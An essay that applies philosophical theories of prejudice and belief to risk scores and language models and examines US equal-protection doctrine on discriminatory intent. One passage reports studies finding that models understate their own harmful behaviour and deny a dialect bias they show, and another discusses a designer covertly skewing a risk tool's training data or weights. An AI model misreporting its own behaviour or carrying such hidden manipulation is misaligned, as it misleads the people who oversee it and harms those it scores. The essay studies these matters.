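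Binns also discusses an account that doesn't depend on mental states, on which discrimination is wrong because it judges individuals by generalisations about their group. A risk score does this by design, since two people with the same entries always get the same score. But almost any other method generalises too. An employer who replaces a rule against hiring smokers with a skills test is still generalising, from test results to performance at work. If generalising were all that made discrimination wrong, a perfectly fair score would be as objectionable as a skewed one.

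### Véliz on moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms are like zombies in a limited way, because they do some of what people do, such as choosing job candidates or estimating who will commit a crime, without feeling anything.

Véliz argues that a moral agent must be able to respond to reasons, and that a consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to them. Nothing can matter to a being that has never felt pleasure or pain. A robot that offers to carry a stranger's shopping is following an instruction, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Véliz therefore concludes that algorithms have neither good will nor ill will. If prejudice is ill will, as Garcia thinks, a risk score can't be prejudiced.

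One objection is that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. Véliz replies that an algorithm can follow only stand-ins for moral reasons. A program designed never to make people cry would not vaccinate children, and its designers could never list every exception. Véliz's more important worry is that blaming algorithms will let the people who designed, bought and supervised them escape blame. Locking up a robot would only look like punishment, because a robot doesn't value its freedom.

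That worry is a good reason to be careful about how we talk, but it isn't evidence about what algorithms are. If an algorithm did have ill will, the claim that it did would be true even if it gave a police department a convenient excuse. People can also share blame, as an employer and a prejudiced employee often do.

A better reply is that not all prejudice requires moral agency. Véliz describes psychopaths as unable to appreciate morality because they lack moral emotions. A psychopath could still be convinced that some race is inferior and refuse to consider any evidence against it. Most people would call that prejudice, and it counts as prejudice on doxastic accounts. So Véliz's argument, if it works, rules out prejudice as ill will but not prejudice as belief. This changes little for a risk score, which doesn't have beliefs either.

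Véliz admits that nobody can prove that algorithms feel nothing, but points out that nobody can prove that rocks feel nothing either. This seems a sufficient answer when the algorithm is a weighted sum of a dozen inputs.

### Discrimination as social impact

In *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, Kassam and Marino (2022) start from structural theories of racism, which locate it in unequal social arrangements as well as in people's choices and intentions. On their view, whether an algorithm discriminates racially depends on whether its use deepens or reduces existing racial inequality, so they don't need to settle whether the algorithm has a mind.

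They give the example of a car insurer that tracks where and when people drive. A low-paid worker with irregular shifts may often have to drive through areas with high accident or crime rates, so the insurer's algorithm raises their premium. Black people in the United States are poorer on average, so they would bear more of the cost. The prediction may be accurate and nobody may have intended harm, but the practice still makes an existing inequality worse.

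Kassam and Marino also reject the idea that discrimination is a lack of *parity*, such as unequal error rates between groups. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which kind of parity COMPAS should have. On the social-impact approach, both measures are too narrow, because a tool could satisfy either one and still help keep a racial hierarchy in place.

Unlike the other accounts, this approach implies that the same formula could be discriminatory in one county, where judges use high scores to jail people, and not in another, where officials use them to offer housing or drug treatment. That seems right if the aim is to decide what a court should do. The approach is also hard to apply, because someone has to work out what would have happened without the tool. Risk scores seem to have changed judges' decisions only modestly on average, so the impact of a badly skewed score might be small.

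Scott objects to political accounts of racism in *persons*, arguing that a few isolated believers in White supremacy would be racists even if their ideas had no effect on society. This objection need not undermine Kassam and Marino's claim about algorithms, since Scott also judges algorithms by their effects. But Kassam and Marino's account is about discrimination, and it doesn't support saying that a risk score has a prejudice.

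The table applies each account to a risk score trained on skewed arrest records.

| Account | Does a risk score meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| False or evidence-resistant belief about a group | Not met | A weight affects one calculation and plays almost none of the other roles of a belief. The false belief about offending belongs to people who misread the score. |
| Hostility or contempt | Not met | The score has no feelings. |
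| Ill will or disregard (Garcia) | Not met | The score can't care about anyone, so it can't callously fail to. It could be racist in a secondary sense if the ill will or indifference of its makers shaped it. |
| Pattern of conduct | Partly met | The score treats groups differently in a stable way, but a person has to act on it. |
| Attitude that biases thought and action (Scott) | Partly met | The score can distort estimates of who offends, but the attitudes it distorts are those of the people who use it. |
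| Social impact (Kassam and Marino) | Met if its use deepens racial inequality | No mental state is necessary. This is an account of discrimination, not of prejudice. |

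## Whether a language model's bias is an attitude of its own

A risk score cannot be prejudiced because it has no beliefs, but prejudice is harder to rule out in a language model. A hypothetical model, based on the combined findings of several experiments, rates people who write in African American English as less intelligent than people who write the same message in Standard American English. When a user asks whether it is biased against speakers of African American English, it answers no. Such a model might believe what its ratings imply, what its answer states, or nothing at all, depending on what a belief is.

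### Three theories of belief and desire

According to *dispositionalism*, a belief is a set of tendencies. Gilbert Ryle's example is a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin, and so tends to tell others so, move warily and shudder at the thought of falling through. Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Desiring something means tending to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and believing something means tending to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true.

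*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) applies this theory to *language agents*, programs that add stored memories, goals and plans to a language model. One agent in Smallville, a simulated town, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if beliefs and desires are tendencies to act, agents like this one have both. Some dispositionalists also require tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of dread, and on their version an agent without experiences could at most be a borderline case of a believer.

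The dialect model's tendencies conflict, as some people's do. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet Black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, she is more surprised when a Black student writes an excellent essay, and her bias affects her grading. Tamar Gendler's view implies that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent, because Gendler takes belief to be the part of the mind that responds to evidence. She calls automatic reactions like Juliet's *aliefs*. David Hunter's view implies that Juliet believes the races are not equally intelligent. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, also rejects the idea that people in such conflicts simply believe what they say.

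Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes in equality or that she doesn't. Someone who is scrupulously honest about everything except their dating life is neither simply honest nor simply dishonest, and a careful description would say when they lie. The same answer seems right for the dialect model, and it implies that the model doesn't fully believe in equality, whatever it outputs to users. Schwitzgebel argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that endorsing a claim is not enough for belief, and that a real believer must also "walk the walk" by acting on it.

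Juliet's words still deserve more weight than the model's denial. Her claim is about the races, so she could admit that she is biased without contradicting it. The model's "no" is a claim about itself, and models' claims about themselves are poor evidence. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation was −0.11. Predictions were slightly better when the models were asked about AI systems in general, and the models understated their own harmful behaviour.

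According to *interpretationism*, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defend, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that an observer can make sense of as the conduct of a rational agent who has them. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted well by treating it as such an agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He excludes simple devices such as thermometers by requiring that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

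Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned a similar idea into a measurement. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as deciding whether a patient needed a test for kidney disease. For each case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. The researchers then checked whether a single number z, between 0 and 1, could account for all the answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

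log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and α and β are fixed for each prompt. If α is 0 and β is 2, a z of 0.6 gives a 69% chance of "yes", and a z of 0.8 gives 94%. For highly capable models, a z estimated from some answers ranked the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse.

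Smolin and Wilder's method could be used to study beliefs about writers who use a particular dialect, although they did not study beliefs about groups. Suppose a single number for each writer predicted a model's ratings, hiring advice and guesses about exam results, and that number fell whenever the text was in African American English. An interpreter would then have good reason to ascribe to the model a belief about these writers, but would still have to explain why the model denies it. The interpreter could say that the model wants to hide its belief, but this explanation should lead to a further prediction, such as franker answers when nothing in the prompt suggests a test. Otherwise, it is simpler to suppose that the model has one habit for rating texts and another for answering questions about prejudice.

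For *representationalists* such as Jerry Fodor, beliefs are inner states that can be true or false, have causal powers and largely behave as common sense expects beliefs to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents easily meet these conditions, because their memories are English sentences that affect what they do. On this view, an agent would clearly have a prejudiced belief if its memory file contained "people who talk like this are stupid" and it acted on that sentence. A chatbot with no such file might have a similar state in its activations, but researchers would have to find that state to show that it does.

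Biased outputs alone don't establish that a model has a prejudiced attitude. Sun and colleagues took a small Llama 3 model's activations for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing task and inserted them into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. The result was 0.188, on a scale where positive numbers mean colour and negative numbers mean race. It was 0.189 when the original prompt made clear that the words were colours, and −0.345 when the prompt used racially typical names. The model's word pairs looked racist, but the activations behind them mainly represented colour.

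### The case for modest attribution

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that people's readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots is some evidence that chatbots have those beliefs, although better evidence could defeat it. They examine two common attempts to defeat it.

One way to argue that a model lacks attitudes of its own is to show that its apparent ability disappears when the task changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model can fail a task for incidental reasons. For example, models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than as single letters. This reply works less well for the word-pairing bias, which reversed when names replaced "black" and "white".

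Dialect bias survives more changes, but its size depends on what the model is rating. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, all 19 models rated texts in African American English lower for professional tone (by 0.77 on average) and the writer's education (by 0.69). The gaps were only 0.18 for intelligence and 0.15 for self-discipline, and a few models did not show them. If the scales are comparable, the models have mainly learned to associate the dialect with less educated writing. This prejudice about language can keep someone from getting or holding a job, but it is quite different from a belief that the speakers are stupid.

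The other strategy is to say that a model only predicts the next word, so its behaviour can be explained without mentioning beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that explaining behaviour by its mechanism need not rule out explaining it by beliefs. Neurons explain a person's behaviour too, and few people conclude that nobody has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that "it predicts the next word" fits every possible output. A model that favoured African American English would also be predicting the next word, so the phrase can't explain why models disfavour it.

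The objection is stronger when it includes the content of the training text. If writers have often treated the dialect as a sign of ignorance, a model trained on their work will tend to do the same. This explains the direction of the bias and how the model acquired it, but not whether it amounts to a belief. To settle that, researchers would need to know whether attributing a belief to the model helps them predict anything they couldn't predict from its training history, such as how it would advise a dialect speaker on choosing a university.

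Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that a model may have a lean kind of belief, an inner state with content and the right causal role, without the emotions and self-awareness that often accompany belief in people. They are much more cautious about consciousness. The dialect model could have a belief in this sense, but the low ratings alone can't show that it does.

### Prediction, parrots and role-play

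Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In their review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, they find no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people ascribe to them. They treat Dennett's approach as a useful strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. This reading is hard to reconcile with Dennett's remark about believers "in the fullest sense".

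The review by Freire and colleagues also covers the argument that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines words without access to what they mean. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that intercepts messages between two stranded people and learns to impersonate one of them. It fails when a good reply depends on something it has never observed. By this argument, a model can't have beliefs *about* dialect speakers, because it has only processed text. However, people can be prejudiced against groups they know only from other people's talk. A defender of the argument can reply that such people have at least met human beings, so the words "lazy" and "stupid" mean something to them. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that whether a model needs that kind of contact depends on disputed theories of meaning.

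The review also warns, more practically, that researchers may be able to read information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Finding a pattern that distinguishes the two dialects therefore doesn't show that the pattern causes the ratings.

According to the *role-play* objection, associated with Murray Shanahan, a chatbot is like an actor, and an actor who plays a bigot need not be one. Freire and colleagues likewise recommend thinking of a chatbot's dialogue as pretence. But developers usually ask their models to play a polite assistant that rejects prejudice, not a bigot, so if anything is part of the act, it is the denial of prejudice. If we discount everything a model says in character, the low ratings are a better guide than the denial to any attitude behind the role.

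Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested how far models believe what they say in such roles. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They then had models play historical characters such as Darwin, and used the probe to score false claims that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an aether. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, training Llama 3.3 70B on a few hundred answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. More thorough character training raised them by 0.12. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the models with lighter training stood by such claims 14% of the time, and those with more thorough training did so 62% of the time.

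So a model can assert something in character while its activations still represent the claim as false, though the gap narrows as the training deepens. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may partly measure how likely a statement is to appear in text, but it would still be worth using on statements about dialect speakers. If a model rates these speakers lower but its activations represent "these speakers are less intelligent" as false, its ratings would look more like Juliet's reactions than like a concealed belief.

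*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) offers another argument against the view that a model's bias is pure role-play. Models that strongly favoured themselves did so only slightly less after the researchers told them to be unbiased, whereas a model that was only playing a role, and playing it well, would have dropped the bias. This bias is different from the dialect bias. Its persistence doesn't show that it is a belief, since reflexes such as blinking also resist instruction.

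### Whose state it is

If the ratings reflect an attitude, it might belong to the people who wrote the training text, the developer, the character the model plays, or the trained network.

Many of the writers the model learned from held the prejudice. But they disagreed with each other, many of them are dead, and none of them has read the message the model is now rating. Their prejudice explains the model's behaviour the way a teacher's prejudice explains a pupil's behaviour. A company that releases a model after researchers have published evidence of dialect bias may be careless or indifferent, but those are attitudes of the people who work there, and they need not include any opinion about the dialect.

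The bias could more plausibly belong to the character a model plays, but the evidence suggests that it belongs to something the model's characters share. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which a model first learns many characters from text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) shows how much can depend on that selection. When prompted to act as a judge, Google's Gemma 2 introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI imitating a judge. After researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, the reply began "I am the gavel". If dialect bias belonged to the Assistant, it should be weak or absent in models that never had one, but GPT-3, which had no preference training, was about as biased as GPT-3.5.

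A model's conversations all share the same network. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the objections to treating that network as a subject. David Chalmers argues that the network is an abstract function, which doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. He prefers the *thread*, the sequence of processing that makes up a single conversation, even if several models take part. Jonathan Birch doubts that anything except the transcript lasts from one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model keeps and reuses its internal results. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st chunk of text draws on 64,000 links to earlier chunks. They think the best candidates for the subject are the model as it runs in one conversation and two others that involve the character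 the model plays.

The answer may depend on the state in question. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times. About half of the variation in the final probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. A judgement that one defendant is probably guilty therefore seems to belong to a particular conversation. But a tendency to judge a dialect unfavourably exists before any conversation starts, so it is more natural to attribute it to the network. Chalmers's point about incoherence matters less here, because attributing the bias to the network requires only this one stable tendency, not a consistent view of the world.

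### Four tests of ownership

A bias is a better candidate for the network's own attitude if it is stable across prompts and characters. The agreement among 19 models from nine organisations is impressive, but it doesn't show whether the bias is stable within any one model. It also points to a common source in the training text, though a shared bias need not be any less a model's own, just as a person's fear of heights is their own even though millions of others have it. Existing studies vary the prompt more than the character. A closer test would have one model rate the same texts while playing a teacher, a judge and a rapper, to see whether the gap in its ratings persists.

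The state should also cause the behaviour. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) comes closest to showing this for dialect. The researchers studied how six models continued a text, and found that most favoured a standard continuation even after a passage in African American English. They calculated a "dialect direction" for each model by averaging the difference between its activations for the two dialects. To find the layers that mattered, they scrambled the dialect features in the input and restored the original activations at one point at a time. Adding the dialect direction at the four most important layers made all six models more likely to continue in the dialect, and worked better than instructions in the prompt. This shows that the models use dialect information when choosing wording. The researchers did not measure whether the same change would raise the models'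 ratings of the speakers, and a claim about prejudice needs that evidence.

Beliefs normally combine with other beliefs. In the text-annotation study, all 19 models also rated writers in African American English as less hireable and angrier, and 18 rated their texts as more toxic. But the bias doesn't seem to carry over to explicit judgments about Black people. A person who thought that speakers of African American English were less intelligent, and who knew that most of them are Black, would probably draw a conclusion about Black people. The models in the study by Hofmann and colleagues associated Black people with much more positive traits when their race was stated. People also keep some of their opinions separate, as Juliet does, so this doesn't rule out a belief, but it makes a fully formed one less likely.

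It also matters how the bias responds to evidence. Researchers could tell a model that the writer of a message has a doctorate in physics and see whether the gap in intelligence ratings closes. If it did, the low rating would look like an ordinary assumption that the model drops when given more information. If it didn't, the bias would persist despite the evidence, which Allport thought distinctive of prejudice. The evidence so far is less direct. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, but a label gives no reason to think better of the speaker. When ChatGPT acknowledged its bias in *Could you be wrong*, its weights stayed the same, so the next conversation would start with the same associations. Juliet might also admit her bias in the evening and grade unfairly the next morning, although her efforts could gradually reduce it over the years.

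### Learned prejudice can still be one's own

Nearly all human prejudice is learned, but it still belongs to the person who has it. A child who picks up contempt for a neighbouring group from parents and schoolmates has a prejudice of their own, and it continues to affect how they treat people after the parents die. So the fact that a model absorbed a bias from its data does not show, as people often claim, that the bias is not its own.

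The best reply is that an adult can examine an inherited opinion and keep it or fight it, whereas a model depends on its developer to retrain it. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, a philosophy blog post, observes that we tend to identify with our conscious attitudes and not with our unconscious ones. This suggests that an attitude becomes fully someone's own when they endorse it. A language model can write a paragraph endorsing or rejecting a stereotype, but models predict their own behaviour poorly, so the paragraph may have little to do with what produces the ratings.

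This reply is a strong argument against blaming the model, but it is less convincing as an argument that the bias is not the model's own. A small child has not examined their contempt either, and we excuse the child without concluding that the contempt belongs to someone else. An unexamined bias can therefore be a model's own in the sense that it is part of the network and guides what the network does.

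A car that pulls to the left has a fault of its own, but we don't call that fault an attitude. A child who has learned contempt differs from the car because the child has other beliefs and wishes, which the contempt distorts. Language models resemble the child in some respects, since their associations affect many kinds of judgement. The present evidence supports calling bias against dialect speakers the network's own disposition, and perhaps a borderline belief, but not a settled belief that those speakers are inferior.

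### Belief without feeling

None of this establishes that a model feels anything. A model could therefore meet a doxastic account of prejudice and fail an affective one.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also treat feeling separately from belief. They think language agents probably have no pleasure if pleasure is a felt quality of experience. If it consists in wanting an experience to be as it is, an agent with suitable desires might have it. Hostility could be divided the same way, and if it is a felt heat or revulsion, it requires consciousness. In a survey that Freire and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher put the chance that any AI system had subjective experience at 1% for 2024 and 25% for 2034. A model's reports of anger or contempt would add little evidence of feeling, because its training text is full of such reports.

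Ill will, which is central to Garcia's account, might not require feelings. If desires are tendencies to act, a system could want a group to do badly without feeling anything. But the dialect experiments don't show such a desire. The models gave harsher answers about the dialect's speakers when a researcher asked for a rating or a verdict. A model that wished these speakers harm would also look for ways to disadvantage them when a task didn't call for it, and would find another way if someone blocked the first.

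## Proving intent when a model made the prediction

A challenge to a biased risk score under the US Constitution can depend on the government's purpose, which is a narrower question than whether the score is prejudiced. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. If a government rule doesn't mention race, a challenger must prove both that it harms one racial group more than others and that the government had a *discriminatory purpose*, which means that it acted because of the harm to the group and not merely in spite of it. An official could have such a purpose without feeling any hostility, for example by keeping Black defendants in jail purely to win votes.

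### Three Supreme Court decisions

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. challenged a written test of verbal ability. Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white ones. The Supreme Court upheld the test, holding that an unequal effect alone does not make a neutral rule unconstitutional. The effect is still relevant evidence, and a court may infer a discriminatory purpose from all the facts together. The justices worried that judging laws by their effects alone would put many tax, welfare and licensing laws at risk.

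*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) made the test stricter. Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for civil service jobs. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, earned the second-highest score on one exam but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators must have known that the law would keep women out of many good jobs. The Court still upheld the law, holding that a claimant must show that the government chose or reaffirmed a policy "at least in part 'because of,' not merely 'in spite of,'" its harm to the group. The case was about sex discrimination, but courts apply the same test to race.

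The third case, *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), concerned criminal justice statistics. A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. McCleskey's lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by David Baldus and two colleagues. Defendants received death sentences in 11% of cases with white victims and 1% of those with Black victims. After the researchers adjusted for dozens of other factors, the odds of a death sentence were still about 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

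The Court assumed the study was valid but rejected the claim by five votes to four. McCleskey had to prove that someone who decided *his* case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, or that Georgia's legislature had adopted or kept the death penalty because of its expected racial effect. *Beyond Intent*, a 2021 note in the Harvard Law Review, sets out the Court's reasons. Many people contribute to a death sentence and they consider many factors, so a statewide pattern is weak evidence about any one person. The state also had no good way to answer the statistics, because lawyers generally can't call jurors to explain a verdict. And Georgia had a legitimate explanation, since its law allowed the death penalty for what McCleskey had done.

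*Beyond More Accurate Algorithms* describes the decision as a barrier to racial justice in criminal cases because it restricts statistical evidence. Audits of risk scores produce this kind of evidence. By contrast, Huq (2019) notes in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* that evidence that a single juror relied on racial stereotypes or animus can be enough to overturn a conviction. A claimant may therefore have a better chance with evidence of one racist remark than with statistics showing a pattern across thousands of cases.

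### A risk score that nobody meant to be unfair

Suppose a county adopts the model that scored residents of neighbourhood X at 5.4% and those of Y at 3.6%. A member of group B who lives in X spends a month in jail because of the score, and sues. The claimant shows that B's average score is higher than A's. A survey shows that the two groups commit the same number of offences, which is better evidence than a real claimant is likely to have.

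The county replies that it wanted to predict arrests and that neighbourhood helped it do so. Under *Davis*, the gap in scores is relevant to intent but not enough to prove it. Under *Feeney*, the claim would fail even if officials had known about the gap from the start, as long as they adopted the model for its predictions. And under *McCleskey*, averages for whole groups don't show why a judge jailed this defendant. The claimant would probably lose, even though the score is unfair to B.

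The original model, which used group as an input, would be much easier to challenge. When a government openly classifies people by race, courts apply *strict scrutiny*. The claimant doesn't have to prove a bad motive, and the government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Johnson v. California*, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a prison policy of separating new arrivals by race for up to 60 days, which the state defended as a way to prevent gang violence. Replacing group with neighbourhood narrows the gap in average scores, but it also removes the claimant's best legal argument.

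The same rule could make it harder to correct for skewed arrests, because a developer who uses race to do so has classified people by race, even if the result is fairer to everyone. Huq argues that a model might lawfully have access to race, partly because courts already tolerate suspect descriptions that mention it. But the argument also relies on a 2016 decision that upheld a university's race-conscious admissions, which is much weaker support since the Supreme Court ruled against such programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023.

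Huq calls the other half of the problem "the trouble with intent". Equal protection law developed to control the discretionary decisions of individual officials, but the bias in a trained model can come from thousands of decisions made years earlier, so a claimant trying to prove intent must first decide whose intent to look for.

### The officers and the designer

Some of the officers who made the arrests may have acted out of racial hostility. One obstacle Huq sees to relying on their motives is that the officers acted separately and for different reasons, and courts have no method for combining those motives into a single intent. Judges already struggle to identify the intent of a legislature, even though its members vote on a common text.

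Second, the officers did not adopt the model. Huq calls the idea that their intent could pass to a later user a "relay-race" theory, and says there is no way to know whether courts would accept it. The Supreme Court has struck down a law because its drafters had passed it decades earlier to preserve white supremacy, but in that case the state was still enforcing the original law. Huq knows of no equal protection case in which one official discriminated and a different official then based a new policy on the results.

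The nearest comparison Huq finds is unfavourable to claimants. When an officer arrests someone on a warrant that another police force has wrongly listed as active, the Supreme Court does not attribute that force's mistake to the officer. Huq admits the comparison is inexact, because those cases are about whether excluding evidence would deter police misconduct.

The relay-race theory is stronger if the same city made the arrests and used the model. New Orleans, for example, began using Palantir's software after federal investigators found serious faults in the city's arrests and records. The city could hardly blame those records on another agency. But it could still say that it adopted the software to reduce shootings and used the only records it had. Under *Feeney*, that answer would probably be enough.

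A designer can also discriminate deliberately. Brenner et al. (2020) consider a "malicious designer" who adds a fixed amount to the scores of one race. This is the easiest case legally, because the designer has the purpose that *Feeney* requires. It is also easy to detect if an expert can examine the formula. A more careful designer could count certain training records more heavily, alter some of the inputs or adjust weights that nobody will check. Brenner et al. think a claimant would probably need a "smoking gun", such as an email, to expose these methods.

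The formula would not reveal the clerk who entered false arrests for members of group B either, because honest records of unequal policing would have produced the same weights. If a private company had employed the clerk, the claimant would also have to connect the clerk's motive to something the county did, because the Equal Protection Clause restricts governments.

Huq adds that a claimant would have to show that the designer would have chosen differently but for race. This may overstate the test, since *Feeney* requires only that the harm to the group be part of the reason for the choice. But even this easier test is hard to meet when a designer can say that a feature improved the predictions, because that is the normal reason for including one.

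Huq also suspects that deliberate manipulation is rare, because people often discriminate to raise their status in front of others, and nobody sees a hidden change to a data set. This is plausible when the motive is open contempt. It is less convincing for a designer who believes that one race is more criminal and wants the tool to reflect that, since this designer doesn't need an audience. Huq counts both cases as the same kind of manipulation.

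### The agency that keeps using the tool

An agency may adopt a tool innocently and then learn from an audit that it is skewed. Brenner et al. set out an argument that continuing to use it would be intentional discrimination:

1. The tool discriminates by race.
2. If a court continues to use it, the discrimination will continue.
3. Allowing discrimination to continue is in effect endorsing it.
4. Endorsing discrimination in this way amounts to discriminating intentionally.
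5. Intentional discrimination violates the Equal Protection Clause.
6. A judge must therefore stop using the tool.

A federal appeals panel accepted similar reasoning in *United States v. Blewett* (2013). In 2010, Congress had reduced the difference between federal sentences for crack and powder cocaine, because the much harsher crack sentences fell mainly on minority defendants. It had not said clearly whether people already in prison should benefit. The panel held that they should, because keeping the old sentences would perpetuate discrimination. The full appeals court reversed the decision seven months later.

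Brenner et al. conclude that the argument fails under current law. Its weak point is the fourth step, because *Feeney* distinguishes knowing about a harm from wanting it. The step is more attractive in moral terms, since a county that reads a convincing audit and changes nothing has done something worse than a county that never suspected a problem. But that county may have done nothing because it was lazy, short of money or convinced that the tool saves lives, and none of these reasons is a purpose to harm group B.

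*Feeney* still leaves claimants a limited way to prove intent, because a government can violate the Clause by reaffirming a policy for a discriminatory reason. When a county renews a contract after an audit, officials have to discuss the findings and may put their reasons in writing. If a sheriff wrote that the tool was worth keeping because it kept members of B off the streets, the claimant would have strong evidence. The renewal may therefore offer better evidence of purpose than the original purchase, when perhaps nobody had thought about race.

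An agency could try to protect itself by never ordering an audit. Gervais and Nay (2026) point out in *The Phantom Agent* that courts sometimes hold people responsible for outcomes they did not consciously aim for, including when they deliberately avoided learning the facts. A court could use this reasoning to treat an agency that uses a risk score as having known about the skew, but knowledge isn't enough under *Feeney*.

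It can also be hard to find a person who made the relevant decision. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. A face recognition program had identified her as a suspect. She stayed in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. The West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's AI tools, and did not know exactly how the software had reached its result. Nobody in Vagle's account singled Lipps out because of race, so this is not an equal protection case. But each agency had relied on somebody else's work, and a claimant who had to prove intent would face the same obstacle.

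### Inferring purpose from effects

*Beyond Intent* proposes a way around these difficulties that would not require the Supreme Court to abandon *Davis*. In some areas, the Court already infers discriminatory purpose largely from effects, if the claimant also shows something else that makes discrimination likely.

Jury selection is the clearest example. Brenner et al. describe how the rule for proving discrimination changed there, and they want a similar approach for risk scores. At James Batson's trial in Kentucky, the prosecutor removed all four Black people from the group of possible jurors. The law at the time required Batson to show that prosecutors did this in case after case. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed defendants to rely on the facts of their own case. If those facts suggest discrimination, the prosecutor must give a reason unrelated to race, and the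 judge decides whether to believe it. In cases about voting districts, the Court has also relied on results and a history of discrimination without identifying any particular official's motive.

*Beyond Intent* proposes three steps for risk scores. The claimant first shows a racial disparity in the scores, then shows that the predicted outcome is open to racial bias. A new arrest, for example, is open to such bias when police treat groups differently. The state must then justify the tool, and it can't do so merely by saying that the tool predicts arrests accurately.

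The proposal would work well for the claimant from neighbourhood X, because the scores differ by group and the survey shows that arrests are a skewed measure of offending. The county's main defence, that neighbourhood helps to predict arrests, would no longer be enough. The proposal therefore addresses label bias directly, unlike the ordinary test for discriminatory purpose.

*Beyond Intent* also argues that *McCleskey* need not bar such claims. McCleskey's statistics combined the choices of many prosecutors, judges and juries, while a risk tool applies one formula to everyone, which the state can examine and explain. The argument is persuasive for the scores but less so for jail terms, because judges often override the scores. A claimant who objects to being jailed must still connect the formula to the judge's decision, so some of the problem in *McCleskey* remains.

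The second step may also be too easy to satisfy. Almost any tool that predicts arrests is open to some racial bias, so the test could come to depend on effects alone, an approach *Davis* rejected. Claimants might still lose at the third step because, as the note concedes, courts have accepted all sorts of explanations from prosecutors who removed Black jurors. The main benefit may be that the state would have to explain the tool, which it can do better than a defendant who can't inspect the software.

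### An organisation whose mind includes its software

If no individual had the required purpose, a claimant might argue that the organisation did. Courts already convict corporations of crimes that require intent, usually by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis explains in a post on the Oxford Law Blogs that this fails when software makes the decision, because the software isn't an employee and has no mental state to attribute. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by replacing a person with a program that behaves the same way, and Diamantis fears that companies will adopt such programs before they are safe.

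Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* draws on a philosophical theory that a mind includes whatever sufficiently assists its thinking. On this view, a calculator or an address book can be part of a person's mind, and an algorithm can be part of a corporation's. A court could apply the article's practical rule without accepting that theory. The court would ask what mental state it would attribute to a company whose employees had behaved as the software did, and attribute the same state to the company that used the software. A later article, *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022), proposes treating an algorithm as an employee for liability purposes if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it.

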